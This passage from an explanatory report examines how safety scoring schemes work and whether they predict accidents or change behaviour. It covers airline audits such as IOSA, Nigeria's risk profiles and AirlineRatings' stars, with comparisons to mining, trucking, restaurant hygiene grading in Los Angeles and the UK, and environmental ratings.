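The authority then scores how complex the airline's operations are, using ten items such as annual flight hours and the number of aircraft, models and destinations. It plots complexity against safety performance on a chart with low-, medium- and high-risk zones. A large airline therefore needs better safety performance than a small one to reach the low-risk zone. Audits or inspections take place at least every 18 months for low-risk airlines, every 12 months for medium-risk ones and every 6 months for high-risk ones. An airline with a finding of the most serious kind does not qualify for the 18-month or 12-month interval.

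The formula gives little weight to an airline's accident record. "No accidents or serious incidents in the last 5 years" is one of nine items in the compliance area, which is a fifth of the total. That makes it worth 1/45 of the score, or about 2.2%, unless the authority adds its own weights, as the procedure allows. Having only one type of aircraft counts for almost as much, at 2%. A low weight is defensible because crashes are rare, but it means that an airline could have a serious accident and lose only about two points out of 100.

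One item is whether staff have an "excellent attitude" to safety, which two inspectors could easily judge differently. Another gives credit if the airline's home country has an ICAO score above 70%. Every airline that Nigeria oversees has the same home country, so this item can't distinguish between them, and the regulator is in effect giving airlines points for its own performance. As safeguards, teams of inspectors have to agree on the profile, which reduces the influence of any one person's opinion, and they are supposed to pay more attention to trends than to absolute figures.

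### AirlineRatings' seven stars

AirlineRatings launched in 2012 to help passengers choose an airline. It awards up to seven stars for the five parameters in its *Airline safety ratings and awards*. The table applies them to an invented carrier, Airline C, which is on the IOSA registry but has had money trouble and was responsible for a fatal crash six years ago.

| Parameter | Stars available | Airline C |
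|---|---|---|
| IOSA registration | 2 | 2 |
| No serious pilot-related incidents over a period of up to two years | 1 | 1 |
| No serious concerns about its operating environment or management | 2 | 1 |
| Not on the European Union's list of banned or restricted airlines | 1 | 1 |
| No fatal accident attributable to the airline in the last ten years | 1 | 0 |
| **Total** | **7** | **5** |

Airline C would get its last star back in four years even if it changed nothing. It would have kept the star if the deaths had resulted from terrorism, pilot suicide or another aircraft straying onto the runway. According to the website, the European list covers only non-European airlines, so a European airline automatically gets the star tied to that list.

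An airline outside IOSA can still get the two IOSA stars if it has operated for 30 years without a fatality. This treats a clean record as equal to an audit, although the two measure different things. For a small airline, such a record is weak evidence of safety. If an airline makes 10,000 flights a year with a true risk of one fatal accident per million flights, it has about a 74% chance of going 30 years without one. An airline twice as dangerous still has about a 55% chance. After a fatal crash, an airline that qualified this way would lose three stars, two for the 30-year record and one for the ten-year record, whereas an airline on the IOSA registry would lose only one.

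In 2018 the website raised the weight of IOSA to three stars and cut the weight of ICAO's country audit from two stars to one (Thomas, 2018, *Airline Safety Rating System upgraded by AirlineRatings.com*). Airlines also earned one star each for staying off the European list, being endorsed by the American regulator and going ten years without a fatality. If Airline C had American endorsement and came from a country that did well in ICAO's audit, it would have had six stars under those rules, compared with five now.

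AirlineRatings relies mainly on other bodies' audits and lists, so its rating depends on how well those bodies did their checks. It uses more of its own judgement in awarding the two stars for operating concerns, which cover political, environmental, financial and managerial problems as well as ICAO's country audits. AirlineRatings doesn't explain on its website how serious a problem must be for an airline to lose a star, so an outsider cannot recalculate the rating from public facts.

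AirlineRatings' own audits are optional and cover only the passenger cabin. Airlines with seven stars can have an auditor fly with them, without the crew knowing, to check things like seatbelt enforcement and the handling of battery packs. The airline receives the findings directly, and if there are no significant concerns, it may earn the label "Seven-Star PLUS". AirlineRatings warns that the label does not mean an airline is safer than others with seven stars.

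The website also offers airlines the rights to use their seven-star logos in their own materials, without stating a price. If airlines pay for these rights, the website has a financial reason to award seven stars, because only airlines with that rating can buy the seven-star logo. This doesn't show that it has inflated any rating, but passengers have no independent way to check the stars that depend on its judgement.

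### Charter ratings

People who hire a private jet often know even less about the operator than airline passengers do. Commercial firms such as ARGUS and Wyvern rate charter operators for these customers, and give their higher ratings only to operators that pass an on-site audit. As with IOSA, the reliability of those ratings therefore depends heavily on the auditors.

The International Business Aviation Council (IBAC), which runs a separate audit scheme for business aircraft, accredits individual auditors and reviews them when their accreditation is due for renewal. Under IBAC's *IS BAO Auditor Accreditation APM 9th Edition*, the review can cover an auditor's performance in past audits, the quality of their reports and their ethical conduct. It can also cover "customer service skills" and the auditor's attitude towards the programme, IBAC and its staff. An operator may give its auditor a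 poor review because the audit produced many findings, so IBAC would have to distinguish complaints about strictness from complaints about rudeness.

### Where the checking is weakest

The schemes differ in what they measure and who uses the results, but they share much of their evidence.

| Scheme | Bands | Who gathers the evidence | Main use |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOSA registration | On or off the registry | IATA's auditors | IATA membership, airline partnerships, regulators' approvals |
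| IOSA maturity assessment | Five levels | IATA's auditors | Private advice to the airline |
| Oman's evaluation | Effective or not, by component | The airline, then inspectors | Time between inspections |
| Nigeria's risk profile | Low, medium or high risk | Inspectors and a state database | Time between inspections |
| AirlineRatings | Up to seven stars | The website, largely from other bodies | Passengers' choices |

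An airline on the IOSA registry earns points in Nigeria's profile and two stars from AirlineRatings. Both schemes also use ICAO's country audits and the airline's accident record. If IOSA auditors overlook a problem, the mistake can raise all three results, so an airline's seven stars and its IOSA registration are not independent assessments.

On-site auditors visit an airline only briefly, on a date it knows in advance. For an IOSA audit, the airline sends its manuals at least three weeks ahead and arranges for the relevant managers to be available. Auditors can check documents, equipment and training records fairly reliably, but they are less likely to see what a tired crew does on a delayed night flight.

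Judgements at the top of the scale, such as whether a system is "mature" or a process "effective", are the least secure because they rely heavily on the assessor's opinion. In IOSA's case, outsiders also can't see the result unless the airline shares it. When two experienced auditors tested the University of Michigan's workplace audit, their scores agreed only slightly. Aviation auditors may do better, since IATA and the regulators put a lot of effort into training them. IATA could test this by sending two teams separately to the same airlines and publishing how often they gave the same maturity levels.

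## Do organisations with better scores have fewer accidents?

A score can show which organisations are safer even if scoring has never prevented an accident. An airline choosing a partner, for example, wants to know which candidates are safer, and may not care whether the audit made them safer. To test a score, researchers need to know how many accidents each group of organisations had and how much flying, digging or driving they did. They also need enough accidents to tell a real difference from chance. The airline industry has published the best-known such comparison for years.

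### The gap between IOSA airlines and the rest

In 2025, airlines on the IOSA registry had 0.98 accidents per million flights and all other airlines had 2.55, according to IATA's *2025 Full Year Accident Update* (2026). The registered airlines had 30 accidents and the others had 21, but the registered airlines made about 3.7 times as many flights. If accidents happen independently, these counts are consistent with a true ratio between the two rates of about 1.5 to 4.5. The gap is therefore unlikely to be due to luck alone, but its size is quite uncertain.

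The table gives the rates for several years as IATA first announced them, in accidents per million flights.

| Year | IOSA airlines | Other airlines | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 0.98 | 2.16 | 2.2 |
| 2021 | 0.45 | 2.86 | 6.4 |
| 2022 | 0.70 | 2.82 | 4.0 |
| 2023 | 0.69 | 1.08 | 1.6 |
| 2024 | 0.92 | 1.70 | 1.8 |
| 2025 | 0.98 | 2.55 | 2.6 |

The accident rate of airlines outside IOSA fell from 4.0 times that of IOSA airlines in 2022 to 1.6 times in 2023, although the rate for IOSA airlines barely changed. Airlines outside IOSA had 22 accidents in 2022 and 11 in 2023. Because 11 fewer accidents worldwide were enough to shrink the gap by more than half, the smaller gap is not evidence that the IOSA audit got worse.

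Five-year averages are steadier, partly because their periods overlap. IATA (2022) gives 0.81 against 2.37 for 2017–2021, and IATA (2024) gives 0.84 against 2.24 for 2019–2023. The 2021–2025 averages are 0.92 and 2.40. The ratio is between 2.6 and 2.9 in all three periods, and these five-year ratios are a better guide to the difference between the two groups than any single year.

IATA also revises its accident rates after publishing them. It first put the 2023 rate for IOSA airlines at 0.69, based on 19 accidents, but its *2024 Full Year Accident Update* (2025) raises the rate to 0.95, based on 27. A year later, IATA raised the 2024 rate from 0.92 to 1.09. It attributes such changes to new definitions of an accident and better data on accidents and flights. The revision to 2021 matters most for the comparison. The rates announced at the time imply about nine accidents at IOSA airlines, but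 a later IATA summary lists 13, which lowers the ratio for that year from more than six to a little over four.

The wording of the announcements can make the gap sound larger than it is. IATA called the 2023 accident rate of IOSA airlines "56% better" than that of other airlines. The other airlines' rate was 56% higher, which means the IOSA rate was 36% lower.

### Fatal accidents

Most accidents in these statistics kill nobody, and only 8 of the 51 in 2025 were fatal. IATA counts an event as an accident if, for example, an aircraft suffers major structural damage that costs more than $1 million or 10% of the aircraft's insured value, whichever is lower. Tailstrikes, in which the tail hits the runway during take-off or landing, were the most common kind of accident in 2025, with nine cases. The overall accident rate does not prove that an airline that avoids tailstrikes is also better at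 avoiding crashes, though it probably is.

IATA also publishes fatality risk, which adds up the share of people on board who died in each accident and divides the total by the number of flights. A crash that kills everyone counts as 1 whether the aircraft carried 10 people or 300. By this measure, the gap between IOSA and non-IOSA airlines even changes direction. IOSA airlines had no fatal accidents in 2021 or 2023, but in 2022 two crashes involving IOSA airlines caused 151 of the year's 158 deaths. Manila Bulletin's *IATA Releases 2022 Airline Safety Performance* (2023) describes the larger one, which killed 132 people in China.

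In 2024, the fatality risk for airlines outside IOSA rounded to 0.00 per million flights. Worldwide, 244 people died on board aircraft that year, and nearly all of them must have been flying with IOSA airlines. The order reversed again in 2025, when the risk rose to 0.45 outside IOSA and was roughly 0.1 for IOSA airlines. A passenger relying on the latest annual figure would have reached opposite conclusions in the two years about which group was safer.

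There are so few fatal accidents that how one is classified can change the comparison. In 2018 a fatal crash involved an aircraft that Cubana, an IATA member, had leased with its crew from Global Air. According to Security Magazine, IATA did not count it as an accident at an IOSA airline because Global Air was not on the registry. The rule is reasonable if the aim is to judge the company whose crew was flying. But Cubana's passengers had presumably bought tickets from a registered airline for a flight that its registration did not cover.

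### Why the gap doesn't show that the audit works

At an event for IOSA's twentieth anniversary, IATA cited the lower accident rate of audited airlines while calling on more airlines to join and more regulators to build IOSA into their oversight. Its director general has also said that the registry's record shows that global standards improve safety. The comparison of accident rates can't support that claim, because audited and unaudited airlines differ in many ways besides the audit.

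One difference is the aircraft. IATA notes that airlines outside IOSA mainly fly turboprops, which have propellers driven by turbine engines, while IOSA airlines largely fly jets. From 2021 to 2025, turboprops had 3.70 accidents per million flights worldwide and jets had 0.98. IATA's figures imply about 3.5 million turboprop flights a year, and about 8.3 million flights a year by airlines outside IOSA. Suppose, as an extreme case, that those airlines made every one of the turboprop flights and that registration had no effect on anyone's safety. Turboprops would make up 42% of their flights, so their expected accident rate would be:

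0.42 × 3.70 + 0.58 × 0.98 ≈ 2.1

IOSA airlines, flying only jets, would have a rate of 0.98. The mix of aircraft could therefore produce about three-quarters of the actual gap between 2.40 and 0.92 without any help from the audit. (Even in this extreme case, most flights outside IOSA are on jets, so IATA may be thinking of the number of airlines rather than flights when it says "mainly".)

The true effect of the aircraft type is probably smaller. IATA members, all of which have to be on the registry, had 1.16 accidents per million turboprop flights, close to the worldwide rate for jets. Much of the danger in turboprop flying therefore seems to depend on who operates the aircraft and where, rather than on the type of aircraft.

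Accident rates vary widely by region. From 2021 to 2025, African airlines had 9.37 accidents per million flights, about fifty times the North Asian rate of 0.18. If IOSA airlines fly more from safer regions, they will have a lower accident rate even if the audit has no effect. Comparing airlines within the same region would be fairer. IATA publishes such a comparison for its members and non-members, but about 100 of the 450 airlines on the IOSA registry are not members, so it doesn't quite compare registered airlines with unregistered ones.

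| Region, 2025 | IATA members | Non-members |
|---|---|---|
| Africa | 1.60 | 22.62 |
| Asia-Pacific | 1.08 | 0.50 |
| Former Soviet states (CIS) | 0.00 | 5.70 |
| Europe | 0.92 | 1.96 |
| Latin America and Caribbean | 0.45 | 6.79 |
| Middle East and North Africa | 0.00 | 7.80 |
| North America | 0.99 | 5.54 |
| North Asia | 0.18 | 0.00 |

Members had lower accident rates in six of the eight regions, often by a wide margin, so region alone does not explain the gap. Some of these rates are based on very few accidents, and the zeros are especially unreliable. Airlines in the same row can also differ a lot. For example, a large international airline and a small cargo operator from the same region may have different runways, weather forecasts and budgets.

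*Flying safe*, a study by Khadivar, Fardnia and Walker of airlines from 70 countries between 1990 and 2016, linked several of these other differences to safety. Airlines had better safety records if their home countries had stricter regulation, stronger law enforcement and better air transport infrastructure. They had more accidents if their directors were less qualified or sat on many boards. An airline with a capable board and a strict regulator is likely to find IOSA easier to pass, and would probably be safer than other airlines even without it.

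An airline's finances may have a similar effect. *Analyzing aviation safety* (Oster, Strong and Zorn, 2013) reviews research on airline finances and safety. Studies of profitability reached mixed results, but one that used bond ratings found that financially stronger airlines were safer. That study could not establish that financial strength was the cause. A stronger airline can more easily pay for an audit, training and newer aircraft, so some of IOSA's apparent benefit could come from its members' finances.

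Airlines that cannot correct their audit findings also lose their registration, and any accidents they have afterwards count against the unregistered group. This would widen the gap in accident rates even if the audit never helped an airline to improve. But it makes the registry more useful to partner airlines, which want it partly to exclude unsafe operators.

IATA's 2024 update reported no fatality risk on jets for airlines outside IOSA, while the rate for IOSA airlines rose. IATA suggested that smaller fleets and shorter routes might have kept the risk low for airlines outside IOSA. That may be right, but such differences could also affect the comparison in years when it favours IOSA.

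Missing data, however, may bias the comparison against the registry. IOSA airlines have to report their accidents to IATA, whereas an accident that damages another airline's turboprop at a remote airfield may never enter IATA's database. Oster and colleagues note that flight data are missing for many of the airlines that have fatal accidents. If IATA misses more accidents outside the registry than on it, the true gap is wider than the published one.

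### What a better test would look like

The most useful study would follow airlines from before they joined the registry until several years afterwards, and compare them with similar airlines that had not joined. No such study appears to have been published. IATA's decision to make registration compulsory for members from 2006 would be a good starting point, because it brought in airlines that might not have joined voluntarily. Researchers would still have to include the members that left or failed, or they would wrongly attribute the effect of those airlines' absence to the audit.

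Such a study would need a lot of flights. Suppose 100 airlines joined the audit at the same time, each made 100,000 flights a year, and their accident rate before joining was 2.4 per million flights. They would have had about 24 accidents a year in total. If the audit prevented a fifth of those, eight years of data from before they joined and eight from after would be barely enough to distinguish the improvement from chance.

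A comparison group is essential because flying has become safer for everyone. Oster and colleagues credit changes including more reliable engines, better flight simulators, and devices that warn pilots when they are too close to the ground. From 2005 until IOSA's twentieth anniversary, registered airlines averaged 1.40 accidents per million flights and the others 3.49. The rates for 2021–2025 are about a third lower in both groups, so the ratio between them has hardly changed. It should have grown if the audit had been making registered airlines safer every year while the others did not improve. This is only a rough check, since IATA has changed its definitions and airlines have moved between the groups. The ratio could also be stable because the audit gave each airline a single lasting improvement when it joined.

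### Country scores and accident rates

Researchers have tested ICAO's standards for national oversight more formally than IOSA. Spence (2013), in *International Standardization Compliance in Aviation*, found that countries that complied more fully with the standards had lower fatality rates, regardless of their wealth or the size of their airline industry. Spence, Fanjoy and colleagues (2015), in a paper of the same title, used a negative binomial regression, a method suited to counts that are mostly low but occasionally very high. They again found a relationship between compliance and fatalities, but national income and population were also associated with fatality rates.

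ICAO has reported a similar pattern for its own audit scores, saying that effective implementation "was shown to correlate with accident rates", according to the Flight Safety Foundation, a non-profit that promotes aviation safety. This is better evidence of validity than IATA has for IOSA, since the scores vary by degree and Spence took account of wealth. It still does not show that raising a country's score would prevent accidents, because a government that can afford qualified inspectors can probably also afford good runways and radar.

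ICAO makes a bolder comparison in its *Report on the Universal Safety Oversight Audit Programme*. It takes the lowest annual rate of fatal accidents between 1975 and 1999, when the audits began, and projects how many fatal accidents growing air traffic would have caused at that rate. The actual number since then has been far lower. But the projection assumes that the rate would never have fallen below that earlier low without the audits, so every later advance in aircraft design or pilot training also widens the gap between projected and actual accidents. ICAO itself credits the fall to several factors, including technology, and not to the audits alone.

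The type of improvement matters too. Between 2014 and 2024, the global average score rose from 62% to 69%. Scores for basic legislation, regulations, government organisation, staff qualifications and technical guidance rose by almost 10 percentage points on average. Scores for licensing, surveillance and the resolution of safety problems, where a government has to deal with airlines, rose by less than 4. If accidents depend mainly on what inspectors do, a country could raise its overall score considerably without much effect on safety. ICAO already calculates a separate score for those three areas, so researchers could test whether it predicts accidents better than the overall score.

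### Mines and trucks

Injuries in mines are far more common than plane crashes, so mine safety ratings are easier to test. Many South African mines adopted the International Safety Rating System in the 1980s. Its auditors award points for parts of safety management such as training, inspections and accident investigation, and a mine receives up to five stars based on the results. In 1988 Eisner and Leger compared South African mines' stars with their injury and fatality rates and found little relationship.

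The checklist may be part of the reason, since the mining version gave far more points for setting standards than for observed compliance with them. Mines also differ in depth and geology. A well-managed gold mine several kilometres underground may have more deadly rockfalls than a badly managed mine near the surface, so a rating of management alone will not predict deaths well unless researchers allow for these differences.

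The American government scores trucking companies on evidence much more directly related to accidents. Its Safety Measurement System uses crash reports and violations that inspectors find at the roadside, such as speeding or bad brakes. More serious and more recent violations get more points, with those from the past six months counting three times as much as those more than a year old. The system adjusts for how often inspectors have checked a company or how much it drives, then ranks it against companies with a similar amount of data. The company gets a percentile from 0 to 100 in each of several categories, where a higher number is worse.

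Large companies have enough inspections and crashes for a percentile ranking to be meaningful, but many American trucking firms own only a few vehicles, and one bad inspection can make such a firm's ranking much worse. Freight companies complained that customers and insurers were relying on unsound figures, and in 2015 Congress ordered the regulator to remove their percentiles from public view. Bus companies' percentiles stayed public, and the regulator kept using the freight percentiles to decide which companies to investigate.

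Congress also commissioned a review from the National Academies, which advise the government on science. In their 2017 report, they judged the system's general approach reasonable, but recommended better data and a trial of a statistical model that would estimate the weights from patterns in the violations instead of relying on expert judgement. The regulator later decided against that model, and in 2024 it announced a simpler revision that groups similar violations and has only two levels of severity.

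### What a score needs in order to track accidents

Evidence from trucking and mining suggests that a score is more likely to track accidents if it measures what people do at work rather than what their manuals say. IOSA auditors check both, but an airline can prepare for their visit more easily than a truck driver can prepare for an unexpected roadside inspection. A score also needs enough evidence about each organisation, and that evidence has to concern the same danger as the accidents. A count of tailstrikes might help predict hard landings, but not whether an airline would respond properly to a fire in the cargo hold.

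A rater also has to test its scores against accidents that happen after it issues them. AirlineRatings takes away a star for a fatal crash in the past ten years, so airlines with fewer stars will have had more crashes even if the stars did not predict crashes in the next ten years. The study of workplace audits in Ontario tested scores against later injury claims but did not establish a link.

IATA could run a more informative test than the one it publishes. It holds the confidential maturity assessments and accident records of its registered airlines, so it could report whether airlines it grades "Mature" go on to have fewer accidents than those it grades "Basic". All of these airlines would have passed the same audit, so differences between airlines that joined the registry and those that did not would not affect the comparison. The airlines would still differ in wealth, fleet and region,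 but IATA has the data to adjust for at least fleet and region.

Fatal accidents are too rare to show whether individual airlines with better scores have fewer of them. From 2021 to 2025 there were about six a year, in roughly 35 million annual flights. At that rate, an airline that makes 100,000 flights a year would have one every 57 years on average. Even with data from all the world's airlines, if those outside IOSA were exactly twice as likely to have a fatal accident as those in it, researchers would need about 11 years of data to have a good chance of detecting the difference.

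A score may change before there is enough data to test it. IATA has moved to risk-based audits, so most of the accident record since 2005 concerns an audit it no longer uses. Testing the new version will take years of new data, and IATA may well revise it again in that time.

Researchers can use more frequent events instead, such as hard landings or aircraft that approach the runway too fast. IATA collects data from more than 100,000 flights a day, which would be enough to compare individual airlines. But this only helps if the frequent events share causes with disasters. Oster and colleagues quote the researcher Eric Lofquist, who points out that when nothing goes wrong, nobody knows whether to credit good safety processes or luck. Anyone rating an industry that has never had a major disaster faces this problem from the start, because there are no disasters to check the scores against.

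## Does publishing a score change what organisations do?

Inspectors in Los Angeles County scored restaurant kitchens for many years before 1998, but diners saw little of the results. The county then began turning the scores into letter grades for restaurants to post in their windows. Because inspectors were already scoring the restaurants, researchers could study the effect of publication separately from the effect of scoring. Governments around the world cited the research as evidence that publishing scores prevents illness. A 2019 re-analysis found that the evidence on illness did not hold up, but it did not change the findings on sales and inspection scores.

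### Grade cards in Los Angeles

In November 1997 a local television station showed hidden-camera footage of dirty restaurant kitchens in Los Angeles County on three consecutive evenings. The county voted for grade cards a month later, and the rule took effect on 16 January 1998. After each inspection, a restaurant received a card showing an A for a score of 90 to 100, a B for 80 to 89, a C for 70 to 79, or the score itself if it was below 70. Each of the county's 88 cities could decide whether to make display compulsory, so for some months restaurants had to post their cards in some cities but not in others.

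Jin and Leslie (2003), in *The Effect of Information on Product Quality*, studied inspection scores, restaurants' revenue and hospital admissions. The average score rose from about 75 in 1996 to about 90 by the end of 1998, but most of the rise came from changes to the inspection, not from the cards. The county dropped a subjective part of the inspection in July 1997, which raised scores by about 8 points, and changed the checklist in March 1998, which added about 2. After allowing for both changes, Jin and Leslie estimated that compulsory display of the cards raised scores by 4.4 points, or 5.3%. Voluntary display raised them by 3.25 points, or 3.9%, although many of those restaurants probably expected display to become compulsory soon.

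These estimates have no true comparison group, because every restaurant that inspectors visited after January 1998 got a card. They rest mainly on comparing scores from before and after that date. Inspectors also seem to have marked more harshly just after the television report, which lowered the last scores before the cards arrived and may exaggerate the rise that followed.

The revenue estimates are more reliable because inspectors visited at random times, so restaurants still waiting for their first card could serve as a comparison group. Sales tax records showed that before the cards, a restaurant's revenue did not change with its hygiene. Once display was compulsory, revenue rose by 5.7% at restaurants with an A and by 0.7% at those with a B, and fell by 1% at those with a C. For a restaurant with average sales of about $260,000 a year, an A was worth roughly $13,000 more in sales than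 a B.

Where display was voluntary, revenue rose by 3.3% at restaurants with an A, and those with lower grades did not do significantly worse. Jin and Leslie suggest that many residents thought display was compulsory everywhere, so they assumed a restaurant without a card had not been inspected yet. A restaurant with a B could then hide its card without losing customers.

Only part of the rise in scores came from cleaner kitchens. The distribution of scores was smooth before the cards, but afterwards it had a tall spike at exactly 90 and a smaller one at 80. Restaurants may have aimed for 90 and then stopped improving. Jin and Leslie think it more likely that inspectors ignored a violation when a restaurant was a point or two short of an A.

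Jin and Leslie (2003) used hospital admissions to test whether restaurant hygiene improved after Los Angeles County introduced hygiene grade cards. In 1998, admissions for food-related digestive illness fell by 13.3% in Los Angeles and rose by 3.2% in the rest of California. Using a statistical model, they estimated that the cards reduced admissions by about 20%. They argued that diners switching to cleaner restaurants could not explain the whole fall, so some restaurants must have become cleaner.

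Nearly 30 jurisdictions have since adopted restaurant grading, including New York City, Seattle and South Korea. *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* (Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader, 2019) found that officials and commentators cited the illness result in 61% of the policy debates it identified.

### Why the illness result did not hold up

The original hospital data ran from 1995 to 1999. When Ho and colleagues collected data from earlier years, they found that southern California had had one of the largest salmonella outbreaks in the state's history just before 1995. The main source appears to have been a single egg ranch. Five southern counties jointly warned the public about raw eggs, and egg producers introduced testing, vaccination and stricter safety procedures. Illness was therefore already falling when the grade cards were introduced. It also fell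 in neighbouring Orange County, which did not grade restaurants.

| Year | Salmonella cases per 100,000 people, Los Angeles | Orange County |
|---|---|---|
| 1994 | 25.2 | 24.8 |
| 1995 | 23.6 | 25.5 |
| 1996 | 21.0 | 21.0 |
| 1997 | 20.0 | 20.3 |
| 1998 | 16.1 | 12.0 |
| 1999 | 11.8 | 11.0 |

Between 1997 and 1999 the illness rate fell by 41% in Los Angeles and by 46% in Orange County. Jin and Leslie had compared Los Angeles with the rest of California, including the north, where the outbreak had little effect. Illness rates in the north had no similar peak, so the recovery in Los Angeles looked like an effect of grading.

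Ho and colleagues then ran a placebo test. They applied the original model to the other southern counties as if those counties had introduced grade cards in 1998, although none had changed its grading policy. The model credited the imaginary cards with reducing food-borne hospital admissions by 24% where display was compulsory and 27% where it was voluntary. For Los Angeles, the same model gave 27% and 24%. (These are slightly larger than the original estimates because the two teams' versions of the hospital data differed a little.)

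The model itself also contained a mistake. To allow for general changes in hospital use, Jin and Leslie included admissions for other digestive disorders, such as ulcers, which food hygiene should not affect. In the late 1990s these admissions rose while food-borne admissions fell. The model allowed the two kinds of illness to follow different trends in Los Angeles but gave them the same trend everywhere else.

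The table shows the effect of this when the comparison group is the rest of Southern California. The figures are changes in the logarithm of admissions after 1998, so −0.19 means a fall of about 17%.

| Type of admission | Los Angeles | Rest of Southern California, actual | Rest of Southern California, shared trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Food-borne | −0.19 | −0.19 | −0.05 |
| Other digestive | +0.08 | +0.09 | −0.05 |

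For each kind of illness, the actual figures changed by almost the same amount in Los Angeles as in its neighbours, so the estimated effect of grading is close to zero. The model's shared trend averages a fall in food-borne illness and a rise in other disorders, so it fits neither. Compared with that trend, Los Angeles appears to have done 0.14 better on food-borne illness and 0.13 worse on other disorders. The model treats the gap between these two results as the effect of grading, which produces an apparent fall in food-borne illness of about 24%.

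Some of the effect remains after the model is corrected if the comparison group is still the rest of California. This remaining effect disappears once the analysis also reduces the influence of the salmonella outbreak. The analysis can do this by adding campylobacter, another leading cause of food poisoning, which the original study left out, or by comparing Los Angeles only with other southern counties.

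| Analysis of compulsory display, 1995–1999 | Estimated change in food-borne admissions |
|---|---|
| Original model, compared with the rest of California | −27% |
| Corrected model, same comparison | −18% |
| Corrected model, campylobacter added | −10%, not statistically significant |
| Corrected model, compared with the rest of Southern California | 0% |

In a reply with the same title, Jin and Leslie (2019) maintained that admissions had fallen in Los Angeles relative to central and northern California. They accepted that the difference from the rest of Southern California was not significant, but suggested that grading in Los Angeles might have improved hygiene in neighbouring counties too, for example if restaurant chains raised standards at all their branches. If so, those counties would be a poor comparison group.

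Handan-Nader and Ho (2019), in *Did Restaurant Hygiene Grading in Los Angeles Immediately Reduce Foodborne Illness*, gave several reasons to doubt that grade cards had an immediate effect. Admissions had been falling since 1994, well before anyone proposed the cards. Los Angeles had over 20,000 restaurants, which inspectors visited once or twice a year, so any benefit should have built up gradually and appeared in Los Angeles first. Instead, the model estimated an effect of the same size across Southern California in the first quarter of 1998. Adding data from 1993 and 1994 also showed that Los Angeles and northern California had followed different trends before the cards, which makes the north a poor comparison group. The outbreak is a much simpler explanation than an instant benefit across 55,000 square miles. Jin and Leslie accepted that the results that include the missing trend are more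 trustworthy.

However, the re-analysis does not rule out an effect of grade cards on illness. The last estimate in the table has a standard error of about 10 percentage points, so the data are consistent with anything from an 18% fall to a 22% rise. In an earlier version of their paper, Ho and colleagues said the sounder designs could not reliably detect even a substantial effect.

Changes in hospital admissions for food poisoning are hard to attribute to grading because few people are admitted and outbreaks cause sharp increases. Jin and Leslie counted between 309 and 431 food-related admissions a year in Los Angeles, so a 20% reduction would be about 60 to 90 people. A single salmonella outbreak linked to the poultry company Foster Farms put about 186 Californians in hospital in 2014. When Ho and colleagues were designing a randomised trial of restaurant grading in Seattle and King County,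 they had planned to use hospital admissions as a main outcome, but the numbers varied too much to detect even a 20% effect.

### Compulsory and voluntary stickers in the UK

Food businesses have had to display their hygiene ratings in Wales since 2013 and in Northern Ireland since 2016, while display is still voluntary in England. The ratings are online for all three countries, so comparing them tests the effect of a sticker on the door rather than of publication as a whole.

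Compulsory display leads more businesses to put up their stickers. In late 2025, mystery shoppers for the Food Standards Agency visited 1,336 businesses and found a sticker at 95% of those in Wales and 92% in Northern Ireland, where display is compulsory, and at 70% in England, where it is voluntary. In a separate audit of 413 English businesses rated 0, 1 or 2, only 71 displayed a sticker, and only one of those stickers showed the current rating. Most of the others seem to have dated from an earlier inspection. Stickers in England are therefore least informative about businesses with low ratings.

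It is harder to tell whether compulsory display has made kitchens cleaner. The Welsh Government (2023) reported that the share of businesses with the top rating of 5 had risen from 44% to 71% over ten years of compulsory display, but ratings might have risen without the law. In the Food Standards Agency's 2025 survey, 71% of Welsh businesses had a 5, compared with an average of 77% across the three countries. The lower Welsh figure does not show that the law failed, because Wales may have started from a lower level or have stricter inspectors.

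Wales also had more food hygiene officers per 1,000 food businesses in 2019/20, with 5.5 compared with 4.3 in Northern Ireland and 2.9 in England, according to the trade magazine The Caterer. More frequent visits and advice could raise standards even without displayed ratings. Council representatives in Wales said in the Food Standards Agency's *Value of FHRS Local Authority research* that compulsory display had helped to raise standards. They know the kitchens well, but they could not observe what would have happened without the law.

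The 2025 survey also asked businesses rated 4 or lower whether they were making changes to improve their rating. In Wales 83% said yes, as did 80% in Northern Ireland and 82% in England. If compulsory stickers put a lot of extra pressure on these businesses, the English figure should be lower. But the question did not measure how much they were changing, and businesses sometimes describe themselves too favourably in surveys. In England, 86% said they displayed their sticker, but the mystery shoppers found that 70% did.

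The two most common changes were better documentation and repairs to the premises. Both can improve a rating without changing how a cook handles raw chicken, although good records can help a manager notice when a fridge is too warm.

Some evidence suggests that publication improved ratings in the scheme's early years. The Policy Studies Institute evaluated the scheme between 2011 and 2014. The share of businesses rated 3 or higher rose significantly soon after the scheme began, according to the agency's summary, which is reproduced in *Does food safety inspection disclosure work in the UK?* on the food safety blog barfblog. Like the rise in Los Angeles, this is a change in inspectors' scores, not in illness.

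Better ratings probably mean safer food on average. A study described in barfblog's *Make it mandatory* found that hygiene scores in England, Wales and Northern Ireland were associated with microbial contamination in food samples from the same premises. This supports the validity of the scores, but the study compared different kitchens. It does not show that a kitchen's food becomes less contaminated when the owner raises the score in response to a sticker, especially if the owner mainly improves the paperwork.

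### Putting the score where people choose

Researchers worked with the city of San Francisco and the review website Yelp to show hygiene scores on restaurants' Yelp pages, where people could see them before deciding where to eat. *Digitizing Disclosure* reports that this reduced purchase intentions by 12% for restaurants with low scores, relative to those with higher scores. The researchers then added a warning only for restaurants with poor scores and high-risk violations, and purchase intentions fell by a further 9%.

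Restaurants that received a warning were also less likely to get a second one, so the publicity seems to have affected managers as well as diners. Inspection results were again the measure of improvement, and they could rise for the same reasons as in Los Angeles.

Among businesses with their own website, only 9% in England, 8% in Wales and 2% in Northern Ireland displayed their rating on it, although about 95% of businesses in each country supported making online display compulsory on at least one kind of platform. Customers who order from a restaurant's website don't see the sticker on its door, so making the sticker compulsory does little to inform their choice.

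### Company ratings, polluters and press releases

Outside food hygiene, several studies have examined publicity aimed at investors, neighbours and other employers. *How Firms Respond to Being Rated* (Chatterji and Toffel, 2010) studied a private agency that rated companies' environmental performance for socially responsible investors. When the agency extended its ratings to companies it had not covered before, those that received poor ratings went on to improve their environmental performance more than other firms did. The response was strongest among firms that could improve cheaply and those in heavily regulated industries, which had more to gain from a better reputation.

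Indonesia's PROPER programme, which began in 1995, rated factories' pollution control using five colours, from gold (best) to black (worst). The government first praised the best factories publicly and gave the others several months to improve before publishing their colours. Researchers found that pollution fell, particularly at factories with poor records. Pollution is a more direct measure of harm than a score for paperwork. But factories rated black also had reason to fear the regulator, so the improvement may have been due as much to expected enforcement as to public opinion.

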